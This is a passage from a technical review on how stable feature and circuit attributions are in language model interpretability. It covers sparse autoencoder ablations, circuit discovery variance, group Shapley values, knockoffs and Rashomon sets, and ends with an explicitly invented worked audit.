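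The results of two recent experiments on latents appear to conflict. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations during the indirect-object task, using prompts with 16 different names. For each name, at least one latent fired strongly when that name was the right answer. With fifteen of these latents removed together, the model still answered 98.4% of test prompts correctly, and the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task.

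But each latent matters only for its own name. Removing one lowered the lead by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on the others. The top ten latents belong to ten different names, so if all names are equally common, removing these ten should lower the average lead by about

$$\frac{10}{16} \times 0.67 = 0.42.$$

The measured joint drop was 0.39, almost exactly what we would expect from the single effects if about one of the ten latents matters on each prompt. The next five latents made no further difference. Other pathways may well exist, because the model can clearly get the name right without these latents. But showing that those pathways are backups would require removing several latents for the same name, on prompts where that name is the answer, and finding a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects.

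Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found a much larger effect with fewer latents. They studied Gemma-2-2B on tasks whose rules appear only in the prompt. In one, called Word Content, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to find the triggers among distractors and give the right label. The researchers selected latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts and removed them together at the last token. They tested only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For comparison, they removed random sets of other latents with similar firing rates and strengths:

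| Dictionary type | Latents removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |

This is strong evidence that the nine TopK latents matter as a group. The result probably differs from Munigety's more because of how the researchers chose their latents than because of how redundant the two models are. Hoang and colleagues removed latents that nearly every prompt activates, while most of Munigety's fifteen were irrelevant to any given prompt.

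The group result doesn't show how to divide the credit among the nine latents. One latent may account for the whole effect, the task may need all nine, or several may be interchangeable, so that the model fails only when all of those are ablated. Hoang and colleagues rightly don't claim that each latent is necessary. Ablating each latent on its own would help, but nine latents have 512 possible subsets, and only the full Shapley calculation would use them all.

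The result also depends on the dictionary. Removing 25 latents from the ReLU dictionary did far less damage, although the language model and the task were the same. Some of the relevant information may be in ReLU latents that failed the 90% test.

### When a latent never fires

A latent can also score zero under ablation because it was already inactive. Bal (2026) studied this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy model with known features, 22 of which the model represented well. Bal matched each of these features with the latent whose decoder direction was most similar, then ablated that latent on inputs where only that feature was present. In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired on these inputs, so ablating them changed nothing. In a good dictionary, this happened for 2 of the 22.

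The paper's abstract describes the 17 features, or 77%, as having passed the usual test of a good match, a cosine of at least 0.9. The 17 are actually 77% of all the matched features, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal retrained both dictionaries and counted only matches that passed, the figures were 3 of 18 for the poor dictionary and 2 of 22, as before, for the good one.

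Both failures in the good dictionary had cosines above 0.999 in absolute value. Each involved two features that the toy model had placed in opposite directions. The dictionary used one latent for both features, but activations can't be negative, so the latent fired for one feature and stayed off for the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it assigned the latent to both features.

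When a latent doesn't fire for a feature, ablating it gives a score of exactly zero whether or not the model uses that feature. Bal could still change the output for the silent feature by adding the latent's direction with the right sign, so a zero score doesn't show that the direction has no effect. Bal recommends reporting how often a latent fires alongside its ablation score, which takes little extra computation. In a first audit of a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, one of the seven latents that passed the cosine test never fired for its concept.

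## How circuit scores vary between prompts and methods

Researchers also use ablation scores to build circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers use the scores to decide whether to include each component, and a slight change in the scores can reverse some of those decisions.

### From scores to a circuit

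The components are usually attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two of them if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream, and a circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges. The usual way to select a circuit has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair is a near copy of the clean one, but with a different right answer.
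2. Run the model on both prompts. Then run it on the clean prompt again, but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted prompt. The change in the output is that edge's score. This is activation patching, a form of resample ablation.
3. Average each edge's scores over all the pairs.
4. Keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, and drop any that don't connect to the rest.

Patching every edge on 1,000 pairs would take over 32 million runs of GPT-2 small, so researchers often estimate the scores from gradients instead. If an activation changes from $a$ to $a'$, attribution patching estimates the change in the output $M$ as

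$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a).$$

According to *AtP* (2024), two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges.

The formula is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate when the output curves between $a$ and $a'$, as *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between estimated and exact scores. But the errors may be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the error. A popular variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients with the corrupted prompt as the baseline.

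### When two scores are nearly equal

Suppose a researcher keeps the three highest-scoring of five components, and repeats the analysis with new prompts:

| Component | Average score | Average score with new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The circuit changes from A, B and C to A, B and D. Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts across both circuits. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5, even though no score changed by more than 0.01.

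Such swaps become rarer with more prompts. Suppose C's true average is 0.31 and D's is 0.30, and each score varies independently across prompts with a standard deviation of half its average. D will rank above C in about 32% of samples of 100 prompts, 7% of samples of 1,000, and almost no samples of 10,000.

If the scores of C and D have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the swap rate with 100 prompts drops from 32% to 7%. Correlation inflates the variance of regression weights, but patching avoids this because it measures each component separately in a fixed model.

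### The variance study

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much scores and circuits vary in practice. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model has to predict a later year than the one in the prompt.

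For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching score across prompts was often about half the mean score. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Exact patching involves no approximation, so the variation in its scores shows that some edges matter more on some prompts than on others.

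Variation between prompts doesn't by itself make an average unreliable. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of only about 3%. The circuits nevertheless varied a lot. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the data, ran EAP-IG on each and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also repeated the analysis with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts, except that they didn't paraphrase the simple agreement prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index:

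| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
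| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

The index averages 0.561 overall for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Over the five rows with all three values, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that changing the prompts affects the general mechanism less than resampling affects the individual edges. This is doubtful, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size. The datasets probably differed in some other way, since the Llama circuits for the indirect-object task disagreed with the full model on 66% to 69% of bootstrapped prompts but on 15% to 22% of newly generated ones.

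Those high error rates also limit what the study shows, because a circuit that usually gives a different answer from the model is a poor explanation even if it is stable. GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement is not very informative either, because that circuit had only one edge. The best evidence comes from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the circuits matched the model's answer on 89% of prompts but a typical pair shared only about 80% of their edges.

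The choice of method could matter more than the choice of data. On the greater-than task with Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they put in place of a removed edge. One setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10, and the two shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, changing the strength of the noise used to corrupt the prompts also changed the circuits.

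### Three causes of variation

Circuits can change for reasons that call for different remedies:

- Real differences: an edge matters more on some prompts than on others.
- Estimation error: the sample is too small, or the gradient formula is inaccurate.
- Interchangeable parts: several edges can do the same job, and the method picks one arbitrarily.

The exact scores separate real differences from the error of the gradient formula, but only for individual edges in GPT-2 small. The study doesn't separate these causes for whole circuits or test whether any edges are interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with interchangeable parts but don't prove that such parts exist. They also didn't measure correlation between components, so the study provides no evidence that correlation caused the instability.

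*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) provides stronger evidence of real differences. It reports a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. A circuit averaged over both groups may not describe how the model handles either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that circuits for one version of a task often fail on another. Structural overlap was a poor predictor of failure, with a median Jaccard index of 0.45 for pairs of circuits that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

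Wu and colleagues also reduced the estimation error. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, which can put edges in the wrong order if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose the input moves from corrupted ($t = 0$) to clean ($t = 1$). One edge carries $t^2$ and adds the square of that to the output, while another carries $t$ and adds $0.8t$. They contribute 1 and 0.8, but EAP-IG gives the first edge

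$$1 \times \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = 0.67,$$

and ranks it below the other. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves in that step, which gives the correct 1 and 0.8. When they resampled the data, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more.

Better estimates won't make circuits agree if the methods define importance differently. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different signal. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

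How much circuits vary between prompts also depends on the size of the units. When the units were attention heads and MLPs, a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's EAP-IG circuit recurred on at least half of the task's prompts. When the units were individual neurons, the median was 3.9%. But the head-and-MLP circuits were stable partly because they contained components that every task needs. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own.

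### Tiny networks with thousands of explanations

The best way to find out whether several explanations fit equally well is to check them all, which is possible only in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network.

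They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that fit its activations. One can build XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among many other ways. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. They tested each match causally, by checking that changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

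No network had exactly one circuit explanation. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, though only up to about four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of real alternatives. The circuits didn't have to be minimal, so two of them may differ only by an edge that does nothing. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from noise, and many small networks can get four answers right. A language model's behaviour on varied text constrains the explanation much more. Still, the results show that a perfect match with the model's behaviour doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

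### Variance and non-identifiability

Variance is the part of the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows. An explanation is non-identifiable if the data and criteria can't single it out, however much data there is. In the XOR experiment, for example, more data wouldn't have helped because the researchers had already tested all four inputs.

In the example with five components, variance caused the swap between C and D, and 10,000 prompts would have settled their order. If C and D instead work like the inputs of an OR gate, a circuit with A, B and C works perfectly, and so does one with A, B and D. No number of prompts of the same kind will show which circuit is right. A method that patches C and D one at a time would leave out both.

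A method can also hide this instability by always making the same arbitrary choice. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. If C and D can replace each other, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. It returns the same circuit every time on the same data, so its results look stable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which ACDC tested the attention heads within each layer. On the indirect-object task, 608 edges appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

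### Rival circuits in language models

Chen and colleagues also searched GPT-2 for rival circuits, which are something like a Rashomon set within a single model. After finding one circuit for the indirect-object task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit still scored the right name above the wrong one on all the test prompts.

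The two circuits share only 96 edges, about twice the 46 that two random circuits of these sizes would share. When the researchers removed the 1,158-edge circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the shared edges matter a great deal, or the edges outside both circuits interfere with the second circuit. The second circuit can do the task alone, but this doesn't show that the full model relies on it.

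Some non-identifiability comes from using too weak a criterion, since a stricter one rules out more alternative circuits. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two indirect-object circuits was 0.06 when the search targeted only the right answer, and 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of a selected group of 12 neurons with those from a question about only the first step, and did the same for every subset of the group. This often made a model rank the first step's answer ("Simba") above the final answer ("Scar"). Among the questions where replacing the whole group had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in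 common could each produce it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Separate sets of neurons can each be enough to flip an answer even if the neurons can't replace each other. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 and changing any one of four neurons lowers the lead by 1.1. Changing any two of them flips the answer, so there are separate pairs that each suffice, although the effects only add up. Yavuz's data look much like this. An additive formula explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the effects, and separate subsets were more common when the right answer's lead was small.

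### A stable core and practical use

Despite these results, the important parts of a circuit may stay the same while minor edges vary. Méloux and colleagues' variance study offers some support for this. They varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Four edges were in more than 80% of the circuits, though none was in all of them.

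Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The average Jaccard index between circuits for different word frequencies was between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model, and only slightly higher between repeated runs at the same frequency. Edges that appeared at just one frequency improved performance at the other frequencies nearly as much as at their own, so they weren't specialised for that frequency.

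In the four larger models, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges that all conditions shared recovered only 14% to 71% across the five models, and the largest model had the lowest figure. The core is therefore stable only if it can include edges that are missing from some circuits.

Chen and colleagues are more sceptical that a task's circuits share a necessary core. They took the 11 edges shared by 20 indirect-object circuits and found that three of them alone reached 86.7% accuracy. When they banned those three edges, their search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but it could still find one for each of the task's two templates separately. So whether the three edges are a necessary core depends on whether the two templates count as one task.

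The other reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues, who studied tiny networks, grant that one might only require an explanation to predict or control behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives an example of control. In two runs with different example prompts, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors built from them had average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 and changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. The method averages many latent directions, so swapping a few edges hardly affects the result.

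*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varies seven choices in how researchers analyse a circuit and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Even a circuit that reliably controls behaviour on the prompts used to find it may fail on others. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

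## How to test whether an attribution claim is stable

Before testing an attribution, it helps to write down the exact claim and decide which changes it should hold under, because an unstable circuit is a problem for only some claims. Two circuits that differ in a few minor edges can both support the claim that certain attention heads account for most of the effect, but not the same claim about which edge ranks tenth.

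### Which test can overturn which claim

The table shows when each of the four stability tests could overturn five common kinds of claim:

| Claim | Refit | Add a correlated feature | Ablate | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This feature matters | If a good model can do without it | If "matters" means unique contribution | Yes | If the effect is small |
| This group matters | Rarely | If the new feature is outside the group | Yes, by joint ablation | If the effect is small |
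| A matters more than B | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the gap is small |
| The effect is positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the effect is near zero |
| The share is 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a claim is about one fixed language model, the refit test applies only to the probe or dictionary used for the measurement. When a feature has a backup, an ablation score of zero shows that the model doesn't need the feature, but the model may still use it.

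Correlation between features can easily reverse even the sign of an estimated effect. In the worked regression, adding $x_1$ to the model changed the weight on $x_2$ from 0.5 to −0.21. The most direct way to check the sign of a latent's effect is to delete the latent and see which way the output moves. If that takes too much compute, gradients are a better guide than probes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that gradient-based predictions matched the sign of the actual effect far more often than probe-based ones.

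Claims about exact shares are the least stable. Adding a copy of $x_1$ to the worked regression cut the LMG share of $x_1$ from 65% of the explained variance to 38%.

A failed test doesn't always mean that the attribution was wrong. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes a test that removes the top features, retrains the model and checks whether the remaining features keep their ranks. DFKI takes a large shift as a sign that the attribution method isn't robust. But when $x_1$ is removed from the regression, the retrained model uses $x_2$ to predict much of what $x_1$ predicted, so an accurate attribution method should give $x_2$ more credit.

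### Why group claims are firmer

The weights of two correlated predictors are uncertain in a particular way. For standardised predictors with correlation $r$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ data points, the covariance matrix of the two estimated weights is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-r^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -r \\ -r & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $r$ is positive, the errors are negatively correlated, so a sample that overestimates one weight tends to underestimate the other. The errors partly cancel in the sum of the weights and add up in the difference:

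$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1 + \hat\beta_2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{1+r}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{1-r}.$$

| Correlation | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.9 | 20 | 1.05 |

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the data determine the sum of their coefficients more precisely than they would if the predictors were uncorrelated. But the difference between the coefficients, which decides their ranking, has 19 times the variance of the sum. When the correlation is negative, the sum has the larger variance.

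Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, proves a version of this for groups of any size, provided that the group correlates at most weakly with the other predictors. If some correlations within the group are negative, Tsao first flips the signs of some predictors to make all the correlations positive. The paper's example uses a classic dataset of 13 cement samples, where four ingredients predict the heat that the cement gives off. The ingredients form two pairs, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.97. After the flips, the four weights had standard errors between 14 and 39, but the average weight in each pair had a standard error of about 1.5. In the more strongly correlated pair, neither weight was distinguishable from zero, but their average was 11 times its standard error.

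The sum of the weights, though, only measures how the prediction changes when all the features in a group rise by the same amount, not whether the group matters. In the heartbeat example, the weights 1 and −1 add up to zero even though the two channels together predict the target perfectly. To test whether a group matters, one has to remove the whole group.

### Shapley values for groups

A researcher who wants to compare groups can treat each one as a single player in the Shapley calculation. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, work through the case of three features with the first two in a group. If $v$ is the output with a given set of features, the group's credit is

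$$\frac{v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)}{2} + \frac{v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{3\})}{2}.$$

The Owen value then divides this credit among the members. It applies the Shapley value twice, first between groups and then within them (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, *Dimensions of Power*, 2026). The members' Owen values always add up to the group's credit.

This solves the headcount problem from the regression example. Under LMG, $x_1$ and its copy together got 0.279, although $x_1$ alone had 0.239. If the twins form a group, the group gets

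$$\frac{0.360 + 0.118}{2} = 0.239,$$

and $x_2$ keeps its 0.129. The Owen value gives each twin 0.12.

Chen, Chen and Ye prove that a group's credit also stays the same under any invertible transformation of the features inside it. For example, a bank could record late payments as "short" and "long" or as "total" and "long", and the group would get the same credit. This is encouraging for sparse autoencoders, since dictionaries trained with different seeds seem to divide much the same subspaces into different latents. But the result carries over exactly only if each set of latents can be computed from the other, and latents that cut off at zero may lose some of the information needed to do that.

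*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) shows that the members' ordinary Shapley values add up to the group's credit if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent of each other. Otherwise the two can differ, so the sum isn't a reliable substitute for the group's credit.

Two papers already use Owen values in language model training. *SCAR* (2025) uses them to divide the reward for an answer among its phrases, which it finds by parsing the grammar. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026) divides the reward among segments of the answer and scores only runs of consecutive segments, because skipping some could leave incoherent text. Both use the credits as a training signal, so good training results would not show that the credits are stable.

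### Who draws the groups?

The main weakness of grouping is that someone has to choose the groups. Naudot and colleagues warn that a new partition creates a new game, so scores from different partitions aren't directly comparable. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, likewise find that the Owen value depends critically on the groups. A researcher could therefore try partitions until a favoured group scores highest. Large groups are also nearly certain to matter, since deleting every latent in a layer will change almost any behaviour.

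There are several replies, none of them complete:

- Fix the rule for drawing groups before computing any scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes this furthest by fixing a library of concepts before training the language model, so that every trained model has to use the same ones. This removes the researcher's freedom to choose afterwards but doesn't show that the library is right.
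- Report more than one grouping. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard and suggest computing several explanations, for instance with groups based on meaning and groups based on dependence.
- Use the loss from removing the whole group. Unlike a Shapley credit, this loss doesn't depend on how the researcher has grouped everything else.
- Compare the group with random groups of the same size and similar firing rates, as Hoang and colleagues did in their ablations. This guards against groups that matter only because they are large.

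Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that fine groups of features must fit consistently inside coarser ones. It beat other ways of grouping in their tests on images and tabular data, but they didn't test it on text. A consistent hierarchy can also still put features in the wrong groups.

Grouping features by correlation can also produce different groups than grouping them by meaning. A suppressor correlates with the feature it cleans up, so a correlation-based rule tends to put them together. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has language models sort features into groups and instructs them never to merge features that suppress a concept with features that represent it. Separate groups are better for describing what each part does, but to measure how much information the features supply together, the suppressor should be grouped with its partner.

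### Shuffling only what is new

Conditional permutation importance measures what each feature adds to the others, without grouping features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call ordinary permutation importance flawed because it creates impossible cases. It can also give importance to an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one, and according to *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023), a larger test set doesn't remove this error.

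The conditional version predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction misses. In the worked regression, the best prediction of $x_1$ is $0.9x_2$, so one would shuffle $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ and add it back. The increase in squared error is

$$2\beta_1^2(1 - r_{12}^2) = 0.237,$$

compared with $2\beta_1^2 = 1.247$ for ordinary shuffling. Half of 0.237 is 0.118, which is exactly the loss from refitting without $x_1$. So this method recovers the refitting number without refitting the main model, though it does require a good model of how each feature depends on the rest.

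It also has the same weakness as refitting. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that it can badly underestimate the importance of highly correlated predictors. Two latents that always fire together with the same strength would both score zero, even if the model uses both.

### Counting how often a feature gets selected

Stability selection runs a feature selection method, usually a lasso, on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the features that the method selects in, say, at least 60% of them. This filters out features whose selection depends on a few unusual data points.

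Correlated features can fail the test because they split the selections between them, as *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves for the lasso. Suppose the lasso selects exactly one of two near-copies in every subsample, each half the time, and selects a weaker, unrelated feature in 70% of subsamples. At a threshold of 60%, only the weaker feature passes. Counting how often the lasso selects any member of the cluster, which is 100% here, fixes this, but again requires someone to define the clusters.

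Bootstrapping circuits is a similar method in language model research, since the share of resampled circuits that contain an edge is a selection frequency. *MechSparse* (2026), which uses causal scores to decide which parts of a model to fine-tune, is a smaller example, with two seeds. The scores correlated at 0.999 between runs, and the Jaccard index was 0.967 for the chosen MLPs but only 0.560 for the chosen attention heads. The paper attributes the lower figure to heads with similar scores near the cut-off. A selection frequency of 50% can mean that a component is close to the cut-off or that it shares its function with another component. Joint ablation helps to distinguish these cases.

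### Knockoffs

With thousands of latents, some will look relevant by chance. Knockoffs are designed to limit such mistakes. For each feature, the researcher generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the target beyond what the real features supply. A model then receives the real and fake features together. Each real feature gets the score

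$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight on its fake. If a feature adds nothing, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores is an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. The researcher sets the threshold to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a target.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to a dictionary for Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences and the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With a target of 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 latents, all with scores of at least 0.158. The threshold rule implies that at most 11 latents had scores of −0.158 or below.

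Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but failing to select a latent isn't evidence that it carries no information, especially when latents are correlated. Enkhbayar also treats the most negative scores as a sign of misleading latents, although the method should produce some negative scores by chance.

Strong correlation weakens the test because the fakes have to resemble the originals more closely. When two features correlate at 0.9, this construction produces fakes that correlate at 0.8 with their originals. When the features correlate at 0.99, the fakes correlate at 0.98 with their originals, which makes the two almost indistinguishable to the model. Enkhbayar's version sets one level of similarity for all the latents, so a single set of nearly redundant latents can weaken the test for every latent.

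The guarantee also assumes that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, which fits poorly when latents are often exactly zero. The method also generates the fakes at random, and the paper used one seed. Even a valid selection shows only that a latent helps predict the label when the other latents are known. A suppressor would pass, and so might a latent that the language model never uses.

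Group knockoffs regain some of the lost power by testing whether a group of features as a whole adds information beyond the other groups. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016) applies the error limit to groups instead of single features. According to *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024), this works better under strong correlation because group knockoffs can differ more from the original features and the test no longer has to separate a relevant feature from its irrelevant neighbour.

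### The range over good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, report the full range of disagreement between models. They define a model's reliance on a feature as its expected loss when that feature is scrambled, divided by its normal loss. A value of 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value over the Rashomon set.

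Take the two features with equal weights of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9, a target with variance 1, and a tolerance of 0.002 in squared error. For linear models, the ranges are:

| Scrambled | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| $x_2$ | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Both together | 1.96 | 2.12 |

Every model in the set relies on both features, but we can't tell from the data which one matters more. The range for the pair is less than half as wide as the range for either feature alone. The result also depends on the tolerance. Dropping $x_1$ and refitting increases the error by only 0.017, so with a tolerance above that, the range for $x_1$ would include 1.

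Fisher and colleagues used the method on COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect it, so they studied the models that predicted its scores well and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. The conclusion follows only if at least one of those models relied on these features as much as COMPAS did.

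*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) objects that a range does not estimate the importance itself. The range also covers only one class of models, and *CASHomon Sets* (2026) found that the choice of class can substantially change which features good models rely on.

Nobody can generally compute a neural network's whole Rashomon set, so researchers retrain the network a number of times and keep the good models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls these an empirical Rashomon set. Such a sample can refute the claim that every good model relies on a feature, but can't prove it. For language models, the realistic version is to measure the attribution's range across probes or dictionaries.

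Retraining even a dictionary takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single run predicted which latents would reappear with other seeds, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Researchers could use these statistics to choose which latents to check first, though a latent that looks stable may still not reappear after retraining.

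### A worked audit

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A researcher studies why a language model refuses harmful requests. Three latents in one layer seem relevant: A fires on weapons, B on violence and C on requests for private data. The researcher takes 1,000 prompts that combine these themes and pairs each with a harmless version. To switch a latent off, the researcher gives it the value that it has on the harmless version. The table shows how much each set of latents raises the average refusal score, compared with having all three off:

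| Latents left on | Increase in refusal score |
|---|---|
| A | 1.6 |
| B | 1.5 |
| C | 0.8 |
| A and B | 2.0 |
| A and C | 2.4 |
| B and C | 2.3 |
| All three | 2.8 |

The Shapley credits are 1.05 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.80 for C. The researcher's draft claim is that A is the main cause of these refusals and accounts for 38% of the effect.

The researcher starts the audit by measuring how the strengths of A, B and C correlate over the prompts. A and B correlate at 0.9, and C is nearly uncorrelated with both. Before going further, the researcher writes down a grouping rule: a latent belongs with A and B if its strength correlates at 0.7 or more with either of their original values on the same text.

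Next the researcher draws 1,000 bootstrap samples of the prompts. Each credit has a standard error of about 0.04, and A receives more credit than B in 96% of the samples. By this test alone, the ranking looks stable.

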